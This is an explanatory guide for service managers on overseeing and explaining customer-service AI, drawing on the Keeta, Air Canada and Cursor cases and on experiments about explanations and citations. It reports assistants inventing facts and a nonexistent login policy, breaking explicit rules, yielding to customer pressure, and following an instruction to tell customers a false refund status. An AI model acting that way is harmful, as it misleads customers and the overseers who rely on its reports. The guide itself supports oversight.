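# Explaining customer-service AI to the non-technical managers who oversee it

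## What a service manager oversees, and what can count as an explanation

A customer-service assistant is a program that answers customers' questions in ordinary language on a company's behalf, usually in a chat window. Current assistants run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one word fragment at a time. The company adds its own rules, help pages and connections to its order and payment systems, so the assistant can issue refunds as well as discuss them. When a case is too hard or too sensitive, the assistant hands the conversation to a human agent (a member of staff), which service departments call escalation.

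The person responsible for what the assistant tells customers is often a service manager who knows the refund policy well but has never read a line of code. The manager can change, limit or stop the assistant, but needs some account of why it behaves as it does to do so sensibly. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to supply such accounts. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of the field, Herrera (2025) adopts a definition in which an explainable system gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear to a particular audience. A chart that helps an engineer find a bug may not help a manager understand what the assistant told an angry customer.

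### One refund enquiry, step by step

On 1 August 2026 a customer in Saudi Arabia wrote to a food-delivery service about a charge for an order it never confirmed. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Keeta, the delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, retraces the exchange turn by turn. The customer meant a dessert order from Merchant A, but within five and a half minutes the assistant had repeatedly looked up an older order from Merchant B, shown it to the customer as the one in question, and passed the customer to a human agent.

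The customer's opening message named neither a merchant nor an order number, so the assistant had to find out which order it concerned. Other messages contain two requests, and *FAMA* (2026) lists answering only part of a request among the mistakes such assistants make. Customers also pressure assistants. In the tests that *LedgerAgent* (2026) reports, when an airline assistant made a change that policy forbade, it had often just given in to a customer's objections.

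Along with the customer's message, the model receives standing instructions that the customer never sees. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes two layers of these instructions at Yellow.ai, a company that supplies service assistants. The supplier controls a set of general rules, and a separate text for each client company sets the order of steps, when to escalate and any required wording. Keeta's refund instructions had a rule for exactly this case. If the customer says that the order on screen is the wrong one, the assistant must ask for the right one and must not reuse the earlier result. The assistant broke that rule. Sometimes the instruction itself is at fault. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the company tells its assistant never to say that a refund was denied, and to say instead that the request is with Finance. Nobody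 has sent the request there, so an assistant that follows the instruction exactly tells the customer something false.

The next step is retrieval, the search for company documents that bear on the question. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a collection that is probably typical in kind: ten documents of product rules, a set of questions and answers, a reference text on terminology and common situations, and a map that sets which document takes precedence. Without such a map, an assistant can quote an expired policy word for word. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) simulates a retail company where some records contradict each other and a few rules can't be found by searching because they exist only in the support manager's head.

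The assistant also has to fetch facts about the particular customer. Keeta uses a lookup component to identify the order under discussion. At first, the component returned nothing. After the customer named Merchant A, it returned the Merchant B order, and it did so again after the customer explicitly said this was the wrong one.

The model drafts a reply from all this material. Its draft about the Merchant B order was accurate (the courier had delivered it three days earlier, and there was no refund request) but useless to the customer. A draft can also go beyond the facts. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a lookup returns only "not picked up", and the model writes that the kitchen is still preparing the food. A draft may also never reach the customer. In another Keeta conversation from the same day, three of the model's replies went undelivered, so a log of what the model wrote can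 differ from a record of what the customer saw.

Some enquiries call for an action, such as a refund or a cancellation, and the most common error is failing to take it. *LedgerAgent* attributes 70.3% of the failures in its tests to required actions that the assistant never took, and another 20.4% to actions with a wrong detail, such as the wrong account or amount. A manager who looks only for unusual refunds will miss the customers who should have received one but didn't.

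The last step is the reply or the escalation. After the correction, Keeta's assistant wrote that the customer meant the new dessert order from Merchant A, but the card below the text still showed the Merchant B order, marked as confirmed. The customer clicked to confirm it. The assistant then cited that confirmation and sent the customer to a human agent before anyone had looked at the right order.

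### Four questions, and the evidence for each

A manager who reviews this conversation needs to find out whether the answer was right, why the assistant gave it, how often this goes wrong, and what to change.

To judge whether an answer was right, a manager needs the company's rules and the facts of the case, and tone is a poor guide. The other Keeta conversation looks bad on a quick reading because a frustrated customer asks about the refund for a cancelled order, the assistant never states its status, and the card on screen belongs to a different merchant. The assistant's conduct was judged correct under the company's rules in Keeta's inspection, because the lookup had returned no order and the only reply the rules then allowed was to ask the customer to pick the order from a list. But by the end of the record the customer had still learned nothing about the money, and a manager might reasonably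 conclude that the rule needs work.

The reason for an answer lies partly outside the transcript, the full written record of the conversation. In the Merchant B exchange, only the log of what each company system sent back shows that the lookup had kept returning the old order. Even with the log, Jiang and colleagues do not decide whether the lookup or the model was to blame, because the card reflected both the lookup's output and the model's choice.

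To know how often something happens, the overseer needs a count over many conversations, and needs to know what the count leaves out. Jiang and colleagues ran successive versions of their model through 559 simulated conversations and confirmed faults in 6.42% of them for the first version and 1.97%, or eleven conversations, for the sixth. They treat the rate as a minimum, because it excludes faults that the inspection did not examine closely or could not settle. An experimental version had a slightly lower rate, 1.88%, because it handed the customer to a human agent in its first reply, but it handled only 15.1% of the simulated cases correctly. Rates can also become outdated. Chaitanya and Gundakaram report that assistants' behaviour shifts over days or weeks even when nobody has edited the instructions, which they attribute to random variation and unannounced changes at the model's provider.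 This is a supplier's account, and the causes are hard to verify from outside, but it is reason enough to repeat the count.

The right repair depends on where the fault began. Jiang and colleagues sort confirmed failures by cause and repair each differently: more training for the model, a rewrite for a wrong or ambiguous instruction, an engineering fix for a lookup or connection, and recovery work for a timeout. If the inspection was mistaken, they discard its finding. To separate the causes, they replay the conversation where they can, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. The Merchant B case shows why this is worthwhile, because a manager who read only the transcript would probably have added an instruction to respect customers' corrections, which Keeta already had.

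### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

The reason an assistant gives for its answer may sound good without being the real one, so asking it, though the obvious approach, may not show a manager why it gave that answer.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the underlying model's reasoning. An overseer needs a slightly wider definition, in which a faithful explanation reports whatever produced the answer, because instructions, documents and lookups produce it together with the model. At Keeta, "I checked the Merchant B order because the order system returned it" would have been a faithful explanation, at least of the lookup. A plausible explanation is one that convinces its reader. "No refund is due because the fourteen-day limit has passed" might do that even if the assistant had never opened the order. It would also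 lead the overseer to check the time limit, where they would find nothing wrong.

An explanation can be faithful even when the answer it explains is wrong. The sentence about Merchant B would help because it accurately reports what caused a mistake.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call the reasons that models state "questionably faithful" on several grounds. A model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to the computation that produced that answer. Asking for a reason can also change the answer. Models tend to agree with whoever is asking, so if a manager suggests a cause, the model may well confirm it. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, make the same point with arithmetic. When a model writes that ten apples minus three plus five makes twelve, the text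 does not show whether it did the calculation or reproduced a familiar pattern.

Plausible explanations encourage both overreliance and automation bias. Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, as when an overseer reads the tidy message about the Merchant B order and closes the complaint. Automation bias is the general tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, as when a human agent repeatedly accepts an on-screen "no refund due" without opening the orders.

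Herrewijnen and colleagues still think stated reasons are useful. They propose also judging explanations by whether people can act on them. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is the condition that matters most to a manager.

### What a manager can look at

Several kinds of material can serve as an explanation without any technical training. They differ in which of the four questions they help with.

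- Sources are the documents or pages that an assistant links to in support of an answer. They let the overseer check the answer against the policy, provided that somebody opens the link and the page really supports the claim.
- Stated reasons are the assistant's own account of its answer. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that some models write before answering; it looks like a view of the work in progress, but the doubts about faithfulness apply to it too.
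- A decision record logs what lay behind one answer: the instructions in force, the documents retrieved, the actions taken and the time. It is the best evidence on why an answer came out as it did.
- Written procedures set down in plain language the steps that the assistant should follow. The overseer can read them, correct them, and hold a transcript against them.
- Graded transcripts are conversations that a person or a second language model (a grader) has scored against written criteria. They turn single judgements into something the overseer can count.
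- A counterfactual test repeats a question with one detail changed, to see whether the output changes when it should and only then.
- Aggregate measures, such as the error rate, the escalation rate or the self-service rate (the share of requests closed without a human agent), show how the whole service is doing and explain no individual answer.

The value of a decision record depends on what goes into it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a detailed format in which each log holds the prompts, the replies and every call to another system with its result, and a signed statement adds the relevant policies and the name of an accountable owner. Kainan and Hershman work at the software company JFrog and write mainly about programming, but they name a support case, identified by its ticket number, as another use. A digital signature would expose any later edit but,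 as they acknowledge, would not show that the record was complete or that its claims were true. They describe only a design and report no results from operation.

It is easy to confuse a counterfactual test with asking an AI what it would have decided if a fact were different. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imagined clinic that decides which chest-pain patients to fast-track. The clinic first uses a points rule, under which an abnormal heart trace counts 1, age over 65 counts 0.5, a raised blood marker counts 1, and a patient needs 2 points. A patient with the first two has 1.5 points. When the blood result brings the total to 2.5, everyone can see which fact changed the decision. The clinic then tries a chat assistant. A doctor asks what would happen if only the blood result were different, and the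 assistant replies that it depends on the overall picture. This reply is just another stated reason, so to get evidence, someone has to change the blood result, run the case again and compare the decisions.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, however, that a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and that a missing comma can change the output. An overseer who changes "delivered" to "not delivered" and sees a different reply should run both versions several times before drawing a conclusion.

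### Word scores and the inside of the model

Much of the technical literature takes a different route and looks for explanations in the model's own workings.

Word-level attribution gives every word of the input a score for how much it mattered to the output, often displayed as coloured highlights. The simplest method removes a word and measures the effect. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the reply "please select your order", and 40% once the words "Merchant A" are gone from the customer's message; those words then score 50 points. Another method calculates from the model's internal mathematics how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word. A third, which the tool LIME made familiar, fits a simple stand-in model to the real one's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. It picks the stand-in that minimises

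mismatch with the real model near this input + λ × complexity of the stand-in,

where λ sets how heavily complexity counts. The analyst then reads the word scores off the stand-in.

Mechanistic interpretability goes further into the model and studies its internal components. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe two main objects of study. Features are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to something a person can name, and circuits are connected components that together carry out a task. Researchers test a suspected circuit by altering the activity in one part and checking whether the output changes. Pafla and colleagues discuss a well-known case in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found activity for Texas as an intermediate step toward the answer, Austin.

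Neither approach is much use to a service manager. In the Keeta case, highlights on the customer's words might have emphasized "Merchant A" while the wrong card stayed on the screen. If an engineer had scored the lookup's output as well, the stale order might have stood out, but the log already showed it. Pafla and colleagues add that word scores can shift after changes that make no practical difference, and that highlights can make a wrong answer look well supported. For internal components, they report that Anthropic's method gave interpretable graphs for only about 35% of prompts, struggled with long prompts, and required researchers to group features by hand. Those results concern one method on Claude 3.5, now an old model, and may well have improved. But a service assistant's input is long because it includes instructions, documents and conversation history, and a manager controls the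 assistant through policies, instructions, permissions and escalation rules, none of which corresponds to a named circuit.

One could fairly reply that managers need not use these tools themselves, just as a manager who cannot read the telephone system's wiring diagram calls somebody who can. Pafla and colleagues accept that such methods are valuable for auditing and debugging, including searching for bias. Herrera draws on a distinction between explanations for research and debugging and those for people who use a system or live with its decisions, which suggests a division of labour. Herrewijnen and colleagues would have language models translate specialist findings into plain words and then have the translations checked, because they can omit or invent causes.

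The reply holds only when replay has already ruled out the documents, the instructions and the lookups, leaving the model as the likely cause. It also requires access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents its model usually lacks, so that company depends on the provider's specialists. In either case, the overseer can ask for a prediction about which customers will get a different answer after the repair. The overseer can then check it without technical training by putting those customers' questions to the assistant again.

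## Air Canada and Cursor: reconstructing one wrong answer

Keeta could retrace its failed refund conversation because it had kept the logs. In two better-known cases, involving the airline Air Canada and the company behind the programming tool Cursor, the public has only the customers' side of the exchange and what each company later admitted. That is enough to show that both answers were wrong, but not to determine the cause, which the right repair depends on.

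### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that ruled out requests made after the trip. Rivers (2024) reconstructed these events from screenshots, emails and written submissions in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

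Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a customer could apply for it after travelling. Moffatt bought the outward ticket for $794.98 and, five days later, the return ticket for $845.38, then applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. That was a day before the flight home, so the trip was not yet over, though Rivers does not address this.

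On 5 February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted the answer contained "misleading words", pointed out its link to the correct page, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable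 submission". In his view, a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The airline's other argument sounds more reasonable, because the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A manager should therefore not count on a link to the right policy to excuse a wrong answer, particularly since people seldom opened such links in the experiment described in the next section.

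The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, or $812.02 in all. Rivers set out the arithmetic line by line, and two of the figures are each off by $10. The decision lists the combined cost of the two tickets as $1,630.36, but it was $1,640.36. It also lists the reduced outward fare, with charges and tax, as $474.23, but the correct figure is $464.23. With both corrected, the damages would have been $670.88.

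Nobody can check the chatbot's answer in the same way. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers relied on a general description of what chatbots do. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* raises the possibility that it was a rule-based program, which matches keywords in a question to answers written in advance. If so, the script could have been inaccurate or outdated. Some retellings leave out this uncertainty. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) repeats an executive's remark that counts Air Canada among the companies whose chatbots hallucinated, meaning that a language model made something up. The case doesn't show that a language model was at fault, but it does show that a company may have to pay for a wrong answer from either kind of program.

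### A login rule that did not exist

The Cursor case did involve a generative assistant. Cursor, made by a startup called Anysphere, is a program that helps software developers write code. In April 2025 some customers were logged out whenever they switched devices. When they asked support about it, an AI assistant replied in an email signed "Sam" that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The policy did not exist. The email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, which quotes a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

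Customers exposed the error. One described the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. As the story spread, Goldman writes, there were reports of people cancelling their subscriptions. Many developers work on several machines, so a one-device limit was a serious problem for them.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then replied on Reddit. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* and NDTV's *AI Gone Wild* both quote him as saying, "We have no such policy." He wrote that customers were free to use several machines and that the email was an incorrect response from an AI support bot. He added that the company had changed login sessions to improve their security and was investigating whether this had caused the trouble. He apologized again on Hacker News and wrote that AI replies to support emails now carried a label.

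Customers' own tests were consistent with the suspected software fault. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, one customer reported that a single login had opened more than ten sessions and logged out a second device. Another found that this happened in version 0.48.9 of the program but not in version 0.48.7.

The assistant's email was a plausible explanation in the sense of the previous section. Security is a common reason for limiting devices, and a customer in another forum thread, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, defends such a rule as a fair way to stop account sharing. The email could also have delayed the fix, since a customer who believes the logouts are deliberate has no reason to report a bug.

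Press reports generally describe the policy as a hallucination. They may be right, but the same thread gives some reason for doubt. One reply, written in the company's voice, confirms that "it is true you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time" and promises a fix within about a day. This is hard to reconcile with Truell's statement. If the material that the assistant searched contained a similar sentence, the assistant may have been repeating a muddled company source. Nothing shows that the material did, and the company has not published a log of the retrieved passages, which would settle the question.

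Labeling AI replies tells customers that a machine wrote them, but it doesn't stop the machine from stating another false rule. The company did not abandon automated support. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports Truell's claim that AI had automated roughly 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees. That help desk is separate from the customer service that failed, and the figure doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

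### The entries in a decision record

To trace an answer like these, a manager needs a decision record begun before the complaint arrived. The five most important entries each prevent a particular confusion later.

| Entry | What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the question arrived and when the reply went out | Nobody can tell which edition of the policy applied |
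| Instructions | The full text in force, with its version number | A rule that somebody added after the complaint seems to have been there all along |
| Passages retrieved | The exact text that reached the model, with each document's title and version | An outdated document and an invention look the same |
| Actions taken | Every search, lookup, refund or form, with its result | A refund that the assistant only promised looks like one it made |
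| Model version | The provider's exact name for the model, and its settings | A repeat of the question may test a different model |

The reply should appear beside these entries as the customer saw it, with its links and cards. In the Air Canada case, Rivers quotes the reply from the passenger's screenshot.

The dates in the fare case show why a manager needs version numbers. The airline received the screenshot 86 days after the chatbot gave its answer, and the tribunal decided the case fifteen months after that answer. Well before the decision, the airline had said it would update the chatbot. Once a company has made such a change, asking the chatbot the same question again reveals little about what happened on the original day.

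Evidence can also matter in a dispute. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not supply the relevant part of the contract, so Rivers rejected that defence. The airline also gave no figure for the bereavement fare, although it was in the best position to know it. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380. He drew no such inference about how the chatbot worked, but a company that cannot document its own system's answer could face a similar problem. A decision record might help the company show that it took care, though Rivers does not say how much care would have been enough. The record could also hurt the company, for instance by showing that staff had known about the faulty text for months.

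### Three causes of the same answer

If the airline's chatbot had been a generative assistant and the airline had kept a decision record of the fare conversation, the manager would first compare the reply with the policy in force that day and see that it was wrong. The manager would then look for the 90 days in the retrieved passages.

If the 90 days appear in a passage about bereavement fares, the cause is probably an outdated document. Perhaps the airline once accepted late requests, and an old help article still describes how to make them. The assistant repeated the article accurately. Somebody has to correct or withdraw it, look for copies elsewhere, and take responsibility for keeping the topic up to date. A better model wouldn't help, because it would be given the same article. The manager can also search the records for every other conversation in which the assistant retrieved the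 article, to find customers who may have received the same advice. The airline could then contact them before they book or complain.

In a failed retrieval, the correct page exists but is missing from the passages the search gives the assistant. The search might have returned the airline's general refund rules, with a 90-day limit for sending in the form, and the assistant might have applied that limit to bereavement fares. To confirm this, the manager looks for the bereavement page in the assistant's document collection. Somebody has to add the page if it isn't there; otherwise, an engineer has to find out why the search missed it. For example, the customer may have written "my grandmother died" while the page uses only the term "bereavement travel". A manager who knows how customers phrase such questions can supply twenty variants and check after the repair that each one brings up the page.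 The assistant also needs an instruction to tell the customer that it cannot confirm the rule, and to escalate, whenever a search finds nothing relevant.

The model probably invented the answer if the correct page is among the passages and the reply contradicts it, or if the 90 days appear nowhere in the passages, the instructions or the results of any lookup. Correcting the documents won't help if the model already had the right text. The company has to give the model less freedom on this subject. It could use fixed, approved wording for the bereavement rules, have a second program compare each reply with the retrieved passage before the customer sees it, or send all questions about refunds after travel to a human agent. Adding an instruction never to make up a policy takes almost no effort, but the manager shouldn't rely on it, since Keeta's assistant broke an explicit rule. The manager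 should test any fix by asking the same question many times.

Two of these faults can occur together. If the search finds nothing and the model answers anyway, the result is both a failed retrieval and an invention. Repairing only the search would fix the answer about fares, but the assistant could still make something up the next time its documents don't cover a question.

The manager can test the diagnosis with a variant of the counterfactual test that changes the document instead of the customer's question. An engineer reruns the question several times with the original instructions and model version, but inserts the current bereavement page by hand. If the answers are now consistently right, the fault lay in the document or the search. If they are still wrong, the model or its instructions are probably at fault. The test works only while the provider still offers that version of the model,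 which is one reason to run it soon after a complaint.

A chatbot's answer can include a link to a page whose text the model never received. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct page, but a website can add a link automatically wherever the words "bereavement fares" appear, so a manager can't conclude from the link alone that the chatbot used the page to write its answer. Only the passages entry shows whether the page's text reached the model.

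The record could be much shorter for the rule-based program that McMillan considers possible. It would need to show which keyword triggered which script and when somebody last edited that script. An outdated script is much like an outdated document, and the fix is to rewrite it.

The Cursor case suggests one more cause. When the first customers wrote in, there may have been no document explaining the logouts, because the company had not yet found the fault. Even a perfect search would then have failed to find the right answer. The fix is partly outside the assistant, because engineers have to tell the service department about recent changes and known faults. The assistant also needs permission to say that the cause is still unknown. Decision records would help too, by showing when similar complaints arrive together. One customer's logout could have many explanations, but a dozen similar complaints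 the day after a software update would be a good reason to call an engineer.

### Limits of the record, and the data in it

A decision record shows what the model received, but it cannot show why the model used it as it did. If both the old article and the current page were among the passages and the reply followed the article, the model may have used the article because it came first, because its wording was closer to the customer's, or for some other reason. An engineer could swap the order and run the question again, but the result might not hold for other questions. The manager often doesn't need to know the reason, since withdrawing the old article removes the conflict either way. The reason matters more when the model ignores a correct passage that no other passage contradicted, because then there is no obvious thing to remove.

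The record also contains only what the system was designed to log. If the system does not log a certain lookup, the manager may conclude that it never took place. To check this roughly, the manager can ask the assistant a few test questions that require known steps, such as opening an order and searching for a policy, and then look for each step in the log. Reading records takes staff time, which is counted in the section on the price of oversight.

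Decision records also hold personal data. In the fare case, a full record would have contained the passenger's name, the travel dates and the death of a close relative. If it covered the refund request, it would also have contained a death certificate. Customers share such details to get help with a booking, and few would expect a supplier's engineers to read them. The company should restrict who can open the records, and mask names and payment details before anyone uses them for testing or grading. European law adds further duties, which a later section covers.

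The company also has to decide when to delete the records. Deleting them after thirty days would protect customers' privacy, but in the fare case it would have destroyed the evidence almost two months before the screenshot arrived. One compromise is to keep the versions, document titles and times for longer than the customer's words. The manager could still see which article an old answer was based on, but could no longer replay the conversation exactly. If the shortened record keeps a booking number, it can still be traced to a particular person and needs the same protection as the full record.

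## An experiment on stated reasons and source links

Overseers don't open the decision record for most answers. When they skim a day's replies, they usually see only the answer, perhaps with a stated reason and a few source links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasons and links help ordinary people notice that an answer is wrong.

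### A quiz in which half the answers were wrong

In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. To find questions that people could not answer from memory, the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity.

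The replies varied in three ways. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with or without a paragraph of explanation and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was wrong half the time, though nobody told them this. They could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was right and then why the wrong answer was right, and it produced fluent arguments for both. Without source links, participants rated the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

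| Theta's reply | Agreed with a wrong answer | Agreed with a right answer | Opened a link (wrong / right answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% | no links |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | no links |
| Answer and links | 68.2% | 73.4% | 27.9% / 28.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% | 22.1% / 25.0% |

When answers came without an explanation or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of difficult questions. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the agreement rates themselves. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding links raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten.

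### Why links helped and explanations got in the way

Links let people compare Theta's text with another source, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when a linked page contradicted it. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Across all replies with links, people who opened at least one took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

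People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to open a link. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened one. Nearly two thirds of those who did still gave the wrong answer, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may have opened the page without finding the sentence they needed.

When wrong answers had links, adding an explanation brought agreement back up to 76.9%, almost as high as for wrong answers with neither. The explanation seems to have satisfied people. It raised their average rating of the justification from 3.90 to 5.44, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 47.1% to 25.6%. They also opened fewer links, but this drop was only marginally significant, so it probably doesn't fully explain the rise in agreement. Explanations also raised agreement when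 answers had no links.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. Eighty online workers checked factual claims, and those who saw search results together with a model's explanation did no better than those who saw the search results alone.

This doesn't justify removing explanations everywhere. On Kim and colleagues' figures, leaving out the explanation raises participants' accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is right. Links alone therefore lead to more correct decisions overall only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and a company should not use an assistant that inaccurate. An overseer who reviews answers to find errors has a different aim. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, reviewers performing at the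 quiz rates would let through about 34 wrong answers with links alone and 38 with links and an explanation. But with links alone they would also reject about 253 correct answers, compared with 191 with both. A manager who knows the policy should make far fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the trade-off would probably remain.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Theta wrongly answered that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. It also wrongly answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself like this, 69.7% of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

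This is weaker evidence than the results on links. Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's output rather than planning them. The three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways. In all three cases, the contradiction gave readers the correct facts, so an explanation with two conflicting falsehoods might help much less. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would make readers doubt a right answer.

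Inconsistency in an explanation is still worth looking for, since finding it takes only a careful reading. If an assistant writes that a parcel arrived on 3 March, that today is 12 March, and that the fourteen-day return period is therefore over, the overseer can see that only nine days have passed and reject the answer without opening a source. However, a consistent explanation does not prove that the answer is right, and people accepted wrong answers most often when the explanation was consistent.

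Asking the assistant to explain itself again is a poor substitute. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 repeated tasks, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

### How to check a source

Suppose a customer bought earrings in a sale, and the assistant tells her she can return them within 30 days and links to the returns page. The overseer first opens the link and checks that it leads to the current page for the customer's country.

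Next, the overseer looks for the sentence that contains the claim, for instance by searching the page for "30 days". If there is no such sentence, the claim is unsupported, even if the page looks relevant.

The last step is to check whether the sentence applies to this customer's case. The returns page may allow 30 days for most goods but, three paragraphs later, exclude earrings for hygiene reasons. The assistant could then quote the 30-day rule accurately and still give the wrong answer to a customer returning earrings. The first conditions to look for are product, country, purchase date and customer type. The overseer also has to look up facts about the order, such as its delivery date, in the order system, because a policy page doesn't contain them.

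The overseer can record the results with the five labels that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used to check the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. The labels cover claims that a cited page supports directly, supports only in broader terms, contradicts, or does not address, and claims on which the cited pages conflict with each other. One summary described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

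An overseer should be stricter than Xu and colleagues about whether a source is current. They counted a claim about when the 2026 Oscars would end as supported in broader terms, although the page that gave the time was about the 2025 ceremony. In customer service, the same leniency can let an answer based on an expired policy pass as supported.

### How often citations fail

Chatbot replies sometimes appeal to an authority without linking to a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Among the replies that made a checkable claim or recommendation and that the user then took up, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The collections may not preserve every link that users saw, so the gap could be smaller. When a customer-service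 reply says "according to our policy" without a link, the overseer has to find the policy to check the claim.

A cited source may not support the claim. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims from Google summaries in March and April 2026 and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher failure rate for 3,611 health questions put to Google in September 2026. It estimates that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

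The questions probably explain much of the difference. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sport, while the health questions averaged 44 words and were often complicated. The two teams also used different checking programs. The one in the health study was stricter than human readers, so Agnoli and colleagues corrected its raw result of 47.1%. Neither study covers a company assistant that searches a small collection of the company's own documents. Such an assistant might fail much less often, but the company would have to measure its failure rate to know.

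*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI research tools, defines two ratios that would suit this experiment. Citation accuracy is the number of citations that support their statement divided by all the citations in the answer. Citation thoroughness is the same number divided by all the supporting citations the answer could have given. In the audit's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and it could have given ten supporting citations, so accuracy is 57% (4/7) and thoroughness is 40% (4/10).

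An answer could score perfectly on both and still be wrong or incomplete. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported a summary and how accurate and complete it was by doctors' criteria. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost, rather than false statements. Checking the sentences in a reply won't reveal what it left out, such as a return fee, so the overseer also has to ask what the customer needed to know.

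Even a link that supports the claim may lead to a page the model did not use. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by planting words in retrieved passages. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

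They measured how often planting caused this:

share of claims citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them.

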